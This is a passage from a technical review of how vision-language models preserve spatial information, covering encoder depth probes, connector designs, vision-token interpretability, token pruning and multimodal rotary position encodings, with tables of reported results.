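DINOv2 estimated depth more accurately than even MiDaS, which was trained for that task. CLIP's Vision Transformer produced blurry depth maps that reflected little more than rules of thumb, such as the floor being nearby. On photographs of single objects, where such rules help less, CLIP got the depth of 24% of pixels right, compared with 69% for DINOv2.

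Every encoder had the same type of probe, so the power of the probe doesn't explain the gap. A failure with this probe is also stronger evidence of missing depth information than a failure with a linear probe would be. However, for every encoder except Stable Diffusion, the probe skipped the first quarter of the network, so it would have missed any depth information present only in those layers.

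The two CLIP models in the table learned from the same collection of images and captions and differ mainly in architecture, yet the one that uses ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, scored almost 26 points higher on depth. Captions alone therefore don't explain the Vision Transformer's lower score. Perhaps a CNN's local filters keep information roughly in place, while a Vision Transformer that learns only through its class token can move it or drop it. That can't be the full explanation, since DeiT III is also a Vision Transformer that learned without any loss on its patches, and it did well. A ConvNeXt trained with class labels scored 80.2%, lower than DeiT III. El Banani and colleagues suspect the training objective most, but they had to use public models trained on different data, and they conclude that no single factor explains the weakness.

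Newer encoders have raised the scores further. In *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026), a depth model built on a base-size DINOv3 gets 96.4% of pixels right on the same indoor benchmark, although it uses a different method to read out depth. Other studies of geometry include Lexicon3D, which tests segmentation, the alignment of 3D scenes and finding described objects in them, and Feat2GS, which renders a scene from new viewpoints. *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites both alongside Probe3D as evidence that frozen features contain rich spatial information.

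### Matching points between views

An encoder could represent every visible surface accurately and still have no stable representation of the object those surfaces belong to. To test for a stable representation, El Banani and colleagues matched each patch vector from one photograph of a room to its nearest neighbour in a second photograph of the same room. This method needs no trained probe. A match is correct if the two patches show close enough to the same physical point.

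Features from the middle of Stable Diffusion matched 66.4% of points correctly when the camera had turned by less than 15 degrees, but only 8.4% when it had turned by more than 60 degrees. The DINOv2 layer that did best on small turns fell from 47.1% to 8.4%. When the viewpoint changed a lot, Stable Diffusion matched a chair leg to a different leg in a similar place in the picture. Its features seem to combine the type of part with its position in the image, so they become unreliable when the object is seen from a very different angle.

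Across the encoders, depth scores correlated strongly with scores for surface normals (above 0.82), but much more weakly with scores for matching across large changes in viewpoint. The features therefore describe surfaces as seen from one viewpoint, not a three-dimensional model of the scene. Training on several views can change this. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) reports a method whose matching error stays low even at extreme angles.

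In November 2026, Yang and colleagues asked whether such features could help a multimodal model answer questions about several photographs. They took the features from CLIP, DINOv3 and VGGT, which was trained to reconstruct scenes from multiple views. At first, the model did not see the photographs and could only call tools that compared patch vectors, for example to find matching patches in two images and measure how far the content had shifted. It then wrote a short report, and a fresh run of the same model answered the question using the photographs and the report.

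On 1,000 questions from MMSI-Bench, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 34.4% to 39.5%. Showing the model the raw features as a grey image gave 33.0%. The useful information lies in how the patches relate to each other, and another model can't interpret the numbers in a single vector.

Part of the gain has little to do with geometry. Substituting features from the wrong scene removed the gain, but substituting random noise still gave 36.6%, which was not significantly worse than the correct features. When reports were inconclusive, the model more often chose options such as "cannot be determined", which were sometimes right. The results on camera questions are better evidence, because accuracy rose from 31.4% to 50.6% and the tools worked better on encoder features than on raw colour patches. On multi-step questions, accuracy fell from 36.4% to 26.3%. An earlier version of the method,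 which used one encoder at a time, scored 38.5% with VGGT, 36.3% with DINOv3 and 35.6% with CLIP, the order one would expect from their training.

### Objects, global tokens and the choice of layer

Patch vectors also contain information about which patches belong to the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a probe can reliably recover this information from a pair of patch vectors. The signal occupies only a few dimensions and is clearest in DINOv2. The study does not establish that the encoder's performance on other tasks depends on this signal.

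Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, shows a strong effect of distance that can't be seen in the overall accuracy. The further apart two patches of one object are, the less often a probe identifies them as belonging together. The decline is roughly exponential and levels off above zero in both DINO and CLIP encoders. The signal is therefore weaker for large objects. It also separates two objects of the same class, such as two neighbouring dogs, less reliably than a dog and a chair. Occlusion made no difference once Singal controlled for object size. This pattern looks more like a tendency to group nearby, similar patches than like a label for each object.

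Some patch vectors describe the whole image more than their own patch. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues reported that large Vision Transformers produce a few vectors with unusually large norms, or lengths, only in their later layers. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) summarises the proposed explanation, which is that the network reuses patches with little relevant content to collect global information. In a multimodal model, a vision token from a blank wall may therefore encode the type of scene and little about the wall.

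Darcet and colleagues added registers, extra learned vectors that belong to no patch and can collect global information. The Probe3D results suggest that registers help with some spatial tasks and not others. With them, DINOv2's best score for matching points under small camera turns rose from 47.1% to 56.1%, but its depth score fell slightly, from 93.4% to 92.9%. Registers also didn't stop DINOv3's patches from losing local detail during training, even though the norms stayed stable.

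When Yang and colleagues compared CLIP's final patch vectors with the name of an object, the patches on the object tended to score lower than those around it. This is a known problem, so their tool reverses the sign of the map of scores.

Earlier layers often preserve more local detail. The table gives the share of points that El Banani and colleagues matched correctly for rotations of less than 15 degrees, using features from the end of each quarter of the network.

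| Encoder | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 25.4 | 47.1 | 37.6 | 37.0 |
| DeiT III | 17.6 | 38.3 | 28.5 | 20.7 |
| SAM, trained to outline objects | 8.3 | 35.0 | 52.9 | 55.3 |
| CLIP with a Vision Transformer | 15.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

DINOv2 and DeiT III perform best at their middle layers. CLIP performs best in its first quarter and matches almost nothing after that, while SAM, whose task requires precise outlines, improves up to its last layer. The best layer also depends on what is being tested. For turns of more than 60 degrees, DINOv2 did best at its last layer, scoring 11.2%, probably because recognising the kind of object helps when its appearance has changed.

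Theodoridis and colleagues found a similar pattern inside small multimodal models. At a distance of five metres, their probes could partly recover a pedestrian's walking direction from the middle layers of some encoders, and did worse on later layers. But the last layer isn't always a poor choice. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* builds its depth method around DINOv3's last layer, and Yang and colleagues saw no significant change in accuracy when they used earlier layers of one encoder.

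### Is there a spatial blindspot?

Alam and colleagues argue that multimodal models reason poorly about space partly because their CLIP-style encoders learn to match whole images to captions, and because the image is usually flattened into a one-dimensional sequence. Flattening loses nothing as long as each patch keeps its position encoding, as CLIP's patches do, so the second reason is weaker than it sounds.

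A test by Theodoridis and colleagues also gives direct evidence that caption-trained encoders preserve left and right. Linear probes on the encoders had to identify whether a truck's left or right blinker was on. Two of the models, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, use SigLIP 2 encoders. When all patch vectors were averaged together, the probe performed close to chance. When the left and right sides of the image were averaged separately, chance-corrected accuracy with the truck at five metres reached about 0.85 for Ovis2.5 and 0.73 for Qwen3-VL. From 20 metres on, the blinker covers very few pixels, and too little information remained for either probe.

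To test how the encoder affects answers, Alam and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with SigLIP, SigLIP 2 or AIMv2 in place of CLIP. AIMv2 was trained to predict image patches one after another and then the text, so its loss covers local detail from the beginning. For each encoder, they also trained a version with two-dimensional RoPE in the encoder's attention. The table shows percent accuracy on four of their tests: counting objects (CountBenchQA), judging statements about spatial relations (VSR), a mix of counting and relations (CV-Bench 2D), and image pairs that CLIP tends to confuse (MMVP).

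| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | CountBenchQA | VSR | CV-Bench 2D | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (original) | 46.8 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 57.7 |
| CLIP with 2D RoPE | 29.0 | 57.2 | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 44.2 | 42.7 |
| SigLIP 2 with 2D RoPE | 40.2 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| AIMv2 | 73.9 | 56.2 | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| AIMv2 with 2D RoPE | 71.9 | 60.3 | 43.2 | 56.0 |

AIMv2 brings a large gain in counting. Alam and colleagues attribute this partly to the captions in AIMv2's training data, which would make it an effect of the data as much as of the loss. Every replacement did worse than the original CLIP model on CV-Bench 2D and MMVP, even though MMVP's designers built it around CLIP's failures. The original also scored highest on a test with top-down maps.

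Two-dimensional RoPE raised the VSR score with all four encoders, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, and lowered the CountBenchQA score with all four, by 2 to 18 points. This pattern is more consistent than the paper's description of "mixed" results suggests. VSR scores may have risen because the encoders represented relative position better. CountBenchQA scores could have fallen because the change altered the attention of encoders that had already finished pretraining. Guessing gives about 50% on VSR, so even the best version, at 60.3%, was still poor at identifying spatial relations.

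These results don't support the idea that CLIP's encoder is the main obstacle to spatial reasoning in LLaVA-1.5. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla found that the encoder strongly affects how well a model locates objects, but they compared architectures with the same pretraining, whereas Alam and colleagues changed the loss, the data and sometimes the architecture together. Alam and colleagues also didn't test DINOv2, so their experiment doesn't show whether an encoder with much better depth features would improve the answers.

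## What passes through the connector

Spatial information from the vision encoder can affect the answer only if it gets through the connector. *To Preserve or To Compress* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes connectors that keep one token per patch from those that compress the patches into fewer tokens. Compression makes the model faster, but it means the connector has to combine information from different parts of the image.

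### One token per patch, per block or per query

The simplest connectors process each patch separately. The first LLaVA model multiplied each patch vector *f* by a single learned matrix. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer MLP,

$$x = W_2\,\phi(W_1 f)$$

where *φ* is a nonlinear function. Both versions leave the grid intact. In LLaVA-1.5 the vectors also grow from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, and a second network can usually reverse a map into a larger space. A per-token MLP can therefore keep all the spatial information it receives, although its training doesn't require this.

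Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 merge each block of two by two patches into one token. InternVL does this by pixel shuffle, which rearranges numbers without discarding any. Take a grid of 4 by 4 patches, each with a vector of width *d*:

$$\begin{matrix} v_1 & v_2 & v_3 & v_4 \\ v_5 & v_6 & v_7 & v_8 \\ v_9 & v_{10} & v_{11} & v_{12} \\ v_{13} & v_{14} & v_{15} & v_{16} \end{matrix}$$

Pixel shuffle joins the four vectors of each block end to end:

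$$t_1 = [v_1; v_2; v_5; v_6] \qquad t_2 = [v_3; v_4; v_7; v_8]$$
$$t_3 = [v_9; v_{10}; v_{13}; v_{14}] \qquad t_4 = [v_{11}; v_{12}; v_{15}; v_{16}]$$

The 16 vectors of width *d* become four vectors of width 4*d*. There are 16*d* numbers before and after, so this step loses no information. Each patch's position in its block determines where its numbers go in the longer vector, and the first *d* numbers always come from the top left patch.

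Any loss comes in the next step, when the connector projects each long vector to the language model's width. Suppose it uses a single matrix, cut into four parts with *d* columns each. The first token becomes

$$W t_1 = W_a v_1 + W_b v_2 + W_c v_5 + W_d v_6$$

If the top two patches swap places, the token changes by (*W*ₐ − *W*_b)(*v*₁ − *v*₂), up to sign. When all four parts are equal, this change is zero and the connector acts like average pooling, so the token can show that the block contains something red but not in which corner. When the parts differ, the token can preserve the arrangement. Real models use an MLP, but the principle is the same. Merging also separates some adjacent patches. Patches 2 and 3 lie side by side but end up in different tokens, while patches 2 and 5 share a token even though they touch only at a corner.

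A resampler works differently. It has a fixed number of learned query vectors, such as the 64 in Flamingo, and each query collects information from the whole image through cross-attention:

$$f'_i = \sum_j A_{ij} V_j$$

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that query *i* gives to patch *j*, and *V*ⱼ is that patch's value vector. Every output token can mix information from all patches, and none corresponds to a fixed place in the image. The order of the patches doesn't affect the sum, so if their vectors contained no position information, shuffling the image's patches would leave the output unchanged. A resampler can pass on a location only by copying position information from the patch vectors into its output.

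The table shows how many numbers enter and leave the connectors of three models that Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared in *Lost in Embeddings*.

| Model | Connector | Before | After | Numbers after, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Two-layer MLP | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 400% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Merger of 2 by 2 blocks | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 70% |
| Idefics2 | Resampler with 64 queries | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 40% |

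These percentages are only a rough guide to what a connector can preserve. Neighbouring patches often look alike, so a connector may be able to drop many numbers without losing much information.

### What resamplers keep in practice

In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) tested the Q-Former, the resampler in the early multimodal model BLIP-2. Because the Q-Former also reads the text, they could train a linear probe on its output to predict the box around an object described in words. The probe scored 30.3 when the resampler stayed frozen and 71.7 when the two were trained together. In an easier task, the probe predicted whether a caption placed an object in the correct cell of a 3 by 3 grid. It was right 69.5% of the time with the frozen resampler and 81.4% with joint training, compared with 50% for guessing.

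A stronger, four-layer probe raised the frozen resampler's box score only to 34.5, so the weakness of a linear probe can't explain the low score. Joint training changes the resampler itself, so the higher score shows what its output could hold, not what BLIP-2 passes to the language model. Pantazopoulos and colleagues conclude that the design isn't necessarily a bottleneck and blame training tasks that don't focus on individual objects. The frozen Q-Former also did worse on small objects and on objects far from the centre of the image.

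Lin and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with different connectors. Models whose connectors compressed the patches did significantly worse than the others on fine-grained tasks, such as locating objects and reading text, but about as well at recognising scenes and reasoning. Raising the number of tokens from 64 to 144 helped only slightly.

They did not test pixel shuffle, which may do less harm. In the box test by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, InternVL-3.5 did far better with pixel shuffle than the smaller LLaVA-1.5, which keeps one token per patch. InternVL's stronger encoder and larger training set probably account for much of this lead, but merging blocks evidently didn't prevent it from locating objects.

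### Measuring the loss directly

Li and colleagues measured what changes between the two sides of a connector. In their first method, they found the *k* images most similar to a given image before the connector, and again after it. The overlap ratio is the share of these neighbours that stay the same:

$$R = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_{\text{before}} \cap \mathcal{N}_{\text{after}}|}{k}$$

If two of three neighbours remain, *R* is 0.67. The second method was to train a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output and measure the error. The first two rows of the table come from photographs of 200 bird species, where retrieval means finding another photograph of the same species among the five nearest images. The last row comes from everyday photographs.

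| Measure | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap ratio | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Retrieval before and after (%) | 21.8, 17.2 | 30.8, 25.3 | 11.7, 26.4 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |

Qwen's merger had the lowest overlap ratio, but retrieval more than doubled after it. The merger seems to have rearranged the images so that birds of the same species are closer together. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because Qwen's encoder continued training with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's stayed frozen. The overlap ratio therefore measures change, not necessarily loss. In LLaVA, 60% of the neighbours changed, but the reconstruction network recovered the original vectors well. LLaVA's retrieval fell by about a fifth according to these figures, although the paper's text puts the drop at 41.4%.

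The reconstruction errors are hard to compare between models. The team first scaled the vectors to a standard spread, so a network that always guessed the average vector should have an error of about 1, assuming the error is averaged over all numbers in a vector. By this standard, the reconstruction network recovered nothing from Qwen's connector. The network probably failed to learn, because Qwen2.5-VL can describe images and read documents, which it couldn't do if its connector destroyed everything.

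Li and colleagues reconstructed the vectors with a transformer for the two compressing connectors and with a simple MLP for LLaVA. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA as well, the error on one set of photographs rose from 0.050 to 0.237, so part of the gap between the models comes from the choice of network. They acknowledge that they can't separate information lost in the connector from the limits of the reconstruction network.

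Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. The test used photographs taken by blind people, each with a question and a marked region containing the answer. LLaVA was less accurate when the reconstruction error was high in the marked region, but not when it was high elsewhere. Idefics2 was less accurate when the error was high anywhere in the image, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation between error and accuracy. The result for LLaVA fits the idea that its connector sometimes loses the detail needed to answer a question. But an unusual or blurred patch might also be hard both to reconstruct and to read, even if the connector loses nothing.

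The layout of a few objects in a simple scene can get through a 2 by 2 merger. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) rendered scenes with four to eight objects and trained linear probes on activations inside the language models of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B. The probes recovered each object's position on the ground about as well as a reader given exact pixel measurements. However, Qwen3-VL also sends features from earlier encoder layers to the first layers of its language model, so some of this information may have bypassed the main merger. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) found much finer detail before the merger, where probes read every cell of a 32 by 32 grid, but it is less clear how much of that detail survives.

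### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Researchers have also tried to read vision tokens as words. Neo, Ong and colleagues made an early attempt with the logit lens in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2025). Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *LATENTLENS* that work from this period suggested that vision tokens rarely resemble words when they enter the language model. The tokens were more readable through the logit lens in later layers, which led many researchers to think that the language model gradually translates them into its own representations.

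*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces EmbedLens, a method that compares a vision token with the language model's input vectors for words. It describes the token by the words whose vectors point in the most similar direction. In the early and middle layers of several models, EmbedLens recovered the names of objects in the image more often than the logit lens did.

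Fan and colleagues also grouped the vision tokens of LLaVA-1.5 by similarity and found three types:

- **Sink tokens** are nearly the same in every image. Some have unusually large norms in the vision encoder, and others attract a lot of attention in the language model.
- **Dead tokens** are also nearly the same in every image but attract little attention. They make up about 30% of all vision tokens.
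- **Alive tokens** differ between images and lie closer to the vectors for words. They make up about 60%.

Removing the sink tokens barely changed the average score on a set of standard tests, from 52.7 to 52.8. Removing the dead tokens raised the average to 53.7 and the score for locating objects from 54.0 to 57.7. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered the location score to 48.5. The dead tokens therefore seem to be slightly harmful to LLaVA-1.5.

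Other researchers believe the high-norm tokens store global information about the image. Fan and colleagues dispute this because the average of these tokens hardly differs between images (cosine similarity above 0.99). That figure alone isn't conclusive, since a few very large entries can dominate the similarity and hide smaller differences. The removal experiment is stronger evidence that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need these tokens.

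The 40% share of sink and dead tokens does not hold for all multimodal models. Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, and attribute the groups in LLaVA-1.5 mainly to its CLIP encoder.

To find out how much one alive token can encode, the team made 70 images in which an object or a short piece of text fits into a single patch. They asked the model what the object was, what colour it was and how many there were. The model recognised only six objects, but for five of them it also gave the right colour and number. It could read some short strings, such as "Jack", but often failed on strings that the language model represents as several tokens, such as "tT".

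Colour answers often depended on the background. In one example, the model kept calling a digit green after the researchers painted it blue, but its answer changed when they changed the colour around the digit. One token can thus combine several properties of an object, but some of those properties may come from its surroundings. The test shows that such combinations are possible, but it included too few images and recognised objects to estimate reliably how common they are.

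### Reading tokens as words in context

Krojer and colleagues argue that both earlier methods compare vision tokens with the wrong vectors. One method uses input vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. "Stories" has one vector whether it means tales or the floors of a building, and a rare word such as "belfry" may be split into pieces that mean nothing by themselves. The logit lens uses the output layer, which serves to predict the next token, so it returned "potato" for an image of the word "couch".

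The LatentLens method instead compares vision tokens with the activations of words in context. It runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores activations from eight of the model's layers. For each vision token, it then finds the five most similar stored activations. A vision token from a tall building, for example, matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

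A vision token counted as readable if GPT-5 judged that at least one of its five matches fitted the image. Across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of vision tokens were readable, compared with 32% using input vectors and 24% using the logit lens. In nine of the models, the team had trained only the connector and left the encoder and language model unchanged. Even tokens from DINOv2, which was trained without captions, were consistently readable, and a linear connector worked about as well as an MLP.

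The readable share varied widely among public models. It was 86% in Molmo-7B, between 55% and 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33% to 35% in two larger models. The standard is also generous because GPT-5 could see the neighbouring patches and accept a match to something elsewhere in the image, so a readable token may not identify what is in its own patch. In a stricter test, Fan and colleagues found that at the input only about 2% of the tokens on an object matched its annotated name. The share rose to about 10% after the seventh layer.

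Vision tokens at the input also resembled text representations from the language model's middle layers more than those from its first layers. Most of their closest matches came from layer 8 in one model and layer 16 in another. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It suggests that the connector converts patches into something like words that the language model has already interpreted in context, which would help explain why such a simple connector can work.

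Fan and colleagues found related evidence by changing the layer at which vision tokens enter the model. LLaVA-1.5's average score rose from 52.7 to 53.3 when they retrained it to receive the tokens at layer 5, but fell to 51.3 when the tokens entered at layer 10. The first few layers therefore seem to add little to vision tokens in this model. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the meanings they found affect the model's answers.

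A readable token may still reach the language model in a form it can't use well. For example, a token that resembles the word "tower" doesn't necessarily identify which tower is shown. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues compared 14 multimodal models with the language models they were built from and found that 11 had become worse at recalling facts, such as those about an entity shown in an image. In the affected models they examined closely, the representation of the entity formed too late for the language model's existing recall mechanism to use it.

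### How many tokens a model can lose

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted vision tokens after the connector, then tested models on POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the image. With 75% of the tokens gone, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about 3% in accuracy. This may be because the tokens duplicate one another, because a rough impression of the scene is enough, or because the language model guesses from which objects usually appear together. Guessing from text alone can't explain the result, since the models scored close to chance when given a black image.

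The encoder had also mixed information between patches before the deletion, so the remaining tokens may have contained information about parts of the image whose own tokens were missing. The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* reports the effect of blacking out three quarters of the image, in a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown". Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 78.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 95.7% to 78.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B, much more than after deleting tokens. Mixing in the encoder may explain part of the difference. The black area also hid whole regions, whereas random deletion leaves some tokens in every region.

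Losing vision tokens harms a model's ability to locate objects far more than its ability to answer questions. *Nüwa* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested VisionZip, which reduces LLaVA-1.5's 576 vision tokens to 64. On nine question-answering tests, the model kept an average of 94.5% of its original performance. On RefCOCO, where it has to draw a box around a described object, its score fell from 58.3 to 4.0.

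Part of this collapse comes from how the language model numbers the remaining tokens. Many pruning methods close the gaps left by deleted tokens, and some also change the order, so a token from the bottom of the image can receive a position number that belonged to one near the top. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5's RefCOCO score fell from 56.1 to 15.3 after pruning, but recovered to 51.4 when each token kept its original number. In MiniGPTv2, removing 1% of tokens lowered the score from 87.4 to 18.6, while accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. Deleting so few tokens can't have removed most of the spatial information.

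When only 64 tokens remain, most of the loss probably comes from the compression itself rather than from incorrect position numbers. FastV, another method that Huang and colleagues tested, keeps the original positions and still scored only 2.7. When they spread VisionZip's positions over the full original range, its score rose from 4.0 to 11.6. Averaging neighbouring tokens into a coarse grid gave 12.0.

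These results fit the idea that many of an image's tokens can help identify an object, but fewer can help locate its edges. A model can recognise a dog from a few patches of fur, but drawing a box around the dog requires information about where the fur ends. Tests that mostly involve identifying what is in an image can therefore make a compression method look nearly harmless. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, propose using simple image downsampling to filter existing tests, so that they measure more fairly how much compression harms performance.

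The sensitivity to numbering raises the question of how much position information the vision tokens themselves carry. Chien and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify each patch's exact position from activations in LLaVA's encoder. The probe was right 98.4% of the time at layer 1 but only 2.6% at the layer that feeds the connector. They conclude that the language model must rely mainly on its own position numbers.

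*Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) reports the opposite for the models it tested. Disabling position encoding in the vision encoder did much more damage than disabling it in the language model. Both tests have weaknesses. The probe's 2.6% accuracy is about 15 times the chance rate for 576 possible positions, and a probe that often missed by one patch would score badly even if the vectors encoded approximate position well. Disabling the encoder's position encoding disrupts everything the encoder computes, including object recognition.

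## How the language model recovers the image grid and locates objects

LLaVA-1.5's vision tokens come from a grid of 24 rows and 24 columns, but the language model receives them as one sequence of 576. Counting from zero, the patch in row *r* and column *c* has the index

$$i = 24r + c$$

The patch in row 3, column 5 has index 77. The patch to its right has index 78, and the patch directly below it has index 101, so vertical neighbours are 24 places apart.

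The distance between two patches in the sequence doesn't determine their relative position in the image. In a grid 24 patches wide, the patch 23 places later is, for most patches, one row down and one column to the left. For a patch in the first column, it is at the far end of the same row. To draw a box around an object, the language model needs the width of the grid and each token's column, or it has to get the position from the token's own vector.

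### Rotary position encoding

Most language models mark order with the rotary position encoding (RoPE) that Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed for text. DINOv3 applies the same method to image patches. In a language model, the rotation depends on a token's place in the sequence. At position *m*, each pair of numbers in a query or key turns by the angle *mθ*:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1' \\ x_2' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

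As with image patches, the match between a query and a key then depends only on the offset between them. Each pair turns at its own speed. For vectors of length *d*, pair number *i* uses

$$\theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$$

With *d* = 128, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six positions and the slowest takes about 54,000. Increasing the distance from 24 places to 25 turns the fastest pair by 57 degrees and the slowest by less than a hundredth of a degree. An attention head that attends to the patch directly below therefore has to rely on the fast pairs and combine several of them, because each one repeats.

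The rotation changes which tokens attend to each other but adds nothing to the values they exchange. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) points out that when an image is a single colour, the language model in Qwen2.5-VL therefore receives many copies of one vector. The model's vision encoder uses only rotary encoding, so all patches start out identical, and averaging their identical values gives the same result for each patch. Gemma 3's encoder adds a learned position embedding to every patch, so its tokens differ even for a blank image.

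### Separate IDs for time, height and width

*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives each token three position IDs, (*t*, *h*, *w*), for time, height and width. Its encoding, M-RoPE, divides the pairs of numbers in each query and key into three groups and rotates the pairs in each group by angles that depend on one of the IDs. According to *HoPE* (2025), 32 of the 128 numbers in a query or key encode time, 48 encode height and 48 encode width.

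A text token has the same ID on all three axes, so for plain text M-RoPE works exactly like ordinary RoPE. All tokens of an image share one time ID, and their height and width IDs follow their row and column in the grid. In a video, the time ID rises by one with each frame. The text or image that follows starts one above the highest ID used so far. The table shows a prompt with three text tokens, an image of two rows and three columns, and two more text tokens.

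| Token | Ordinary RoPE | M-RoPE (*t*, *h*, *w*) |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the image | 0, 1, 2 | (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) |
| First row of the image | 3, 4, 5 | (3, 3, 3), (3, 3, 4), (3, 3, 5) |
| Second row of the image | 6, 7, 8 | (3, 4, 3), (3, 4, 4), (3, 4, 5) |
| Text after the image | 9, 10 | (6, 6, 6), (7, 7, 7) |

Vertically adjacent tokens now differ by one on the height axis, whatever the width of the image. The position IDs also grow more slowly, since a grid of 24 by 24 tokens moves the count forward by 24 instead of 576.

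The original M-RoPE assigns the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions to time and a different range of speeds to each spatial axis. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) attributes weaker results on long videos to this imbalance. Qwen3-VL therefore assigns the pairs to time, height and width in turn, so that every axis has both fast and slow pairs.

Researchers have proposed many other variants. VideoRoPE and HoPE reserve the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions for time and shift the image's position IDs so that they are symmetric around the text's diagonal. CircleRoPE places an image's tokens on a ring, at equal distance from every text token. V2PE keeps a single axis but increases the position ID by as little as 1/256 per vision token. *RIG-RoPE* (2026) lists other variants, including MODIX, which adjusts the spacing of IDs while the model runs. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) proposes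 an encoding intended to be independent of the distance between text and image.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough comparison in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on the same data and changed only the position encoding. Their preferred variant, MRoPE-I, cycles through the axes and restarts the height and width IDs at zero for each image, so the IDs for the image in the example above would run from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 2).

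| Position encoding | Questions about images | Boxes for described objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 62.2 | 73.5 |
| M-RoPE | 61.9 | 73.7 |
| VideoRoPE | 57.0 | 72.6 |
| HoPE | 57.1 | 73.3 |
| CircleRoPE | 60.2 | 75.0 |
| MRoPE-I | 63.8 | 75.9 |

Huang and colleagues write that numbering the tokens in one sequence causes significant losses when a model has to locate objects. Their scores for M-RoPE don't support this, since it beat ordinary RoPE by only 0.2 points. MRoPE-I gained 2.4 points, about 1.5 of them from restarting the position IDs.

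The low scores of VideoRoPE and HoPE on images come mostly from documents and charts. On a test with scanned documents, both scored about 60, compared with 83 for ordinary RoPE. When the position IDs of a large image overlapped with those of the text the model was writing, the model sometimes produced endless repetitions such as "1111".

The small gap between ordinary RoPE and M-RoPE is surprising because the Qwen encoder accepts images of many shapes. The language model can't learn a fixed row length, such as 24 tokens, and ordinary RoPE doesn't mark where a row ends. The model must get the width from somewhere else, most likely the vision tokens.

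### Whether the model needs row and column IDs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, tested this by removing the height and width IDs from only some attention operations. M-RoPE affects attention between image tokens, where an offset describes their actual arrangement, and attention between text and image tokens, where the meaning of an offset is less clear. In the example above, the first text token after the image is three steps from the image's first token on every axis, but only one step from the image's last token on the width axis. The model might therefore attend more to part of the image regardless of its content.

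No single set of IDs can remove the second effect and keep the first. Let *x* be a text token and *a* and *b* two image tokens at positions *p*. The rotations satisfy

$$R(p_b - p_a) = R(p_a - p_x)^\top R(p_b - p_x)$$

If the text token has the same relative position to both image tokens, the two rotations on the right are equal and cancel, so position doesn't distinguish *a* from *b*. CircleRoPE is not an exception to this. Its image tokens are equally far from the text, but each axis rotates separately, so equal distances don't produce equal rotations.

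Liu and colleagues instead used different IDs for the two kinds of attention, both in released Qwen3-VL models without retraining and in models they trained with the changed IDs from the start. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box reaches a threshold. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes for the versions with four billion parameters.

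| Height and width IDs | Released model, IoU 0.5 | Newly trained, IoU 0.5 | Newly trained, IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used everywhere | 87.1 | 86.4 | 28.0 |
| Not between text and image | 87.0 | 86.5 | 29.2 |
| Not between image tokens | 16.3 | 85.9 | 23.9 |
| Not used at all | 16.4 | 86.2 | 26.2 |

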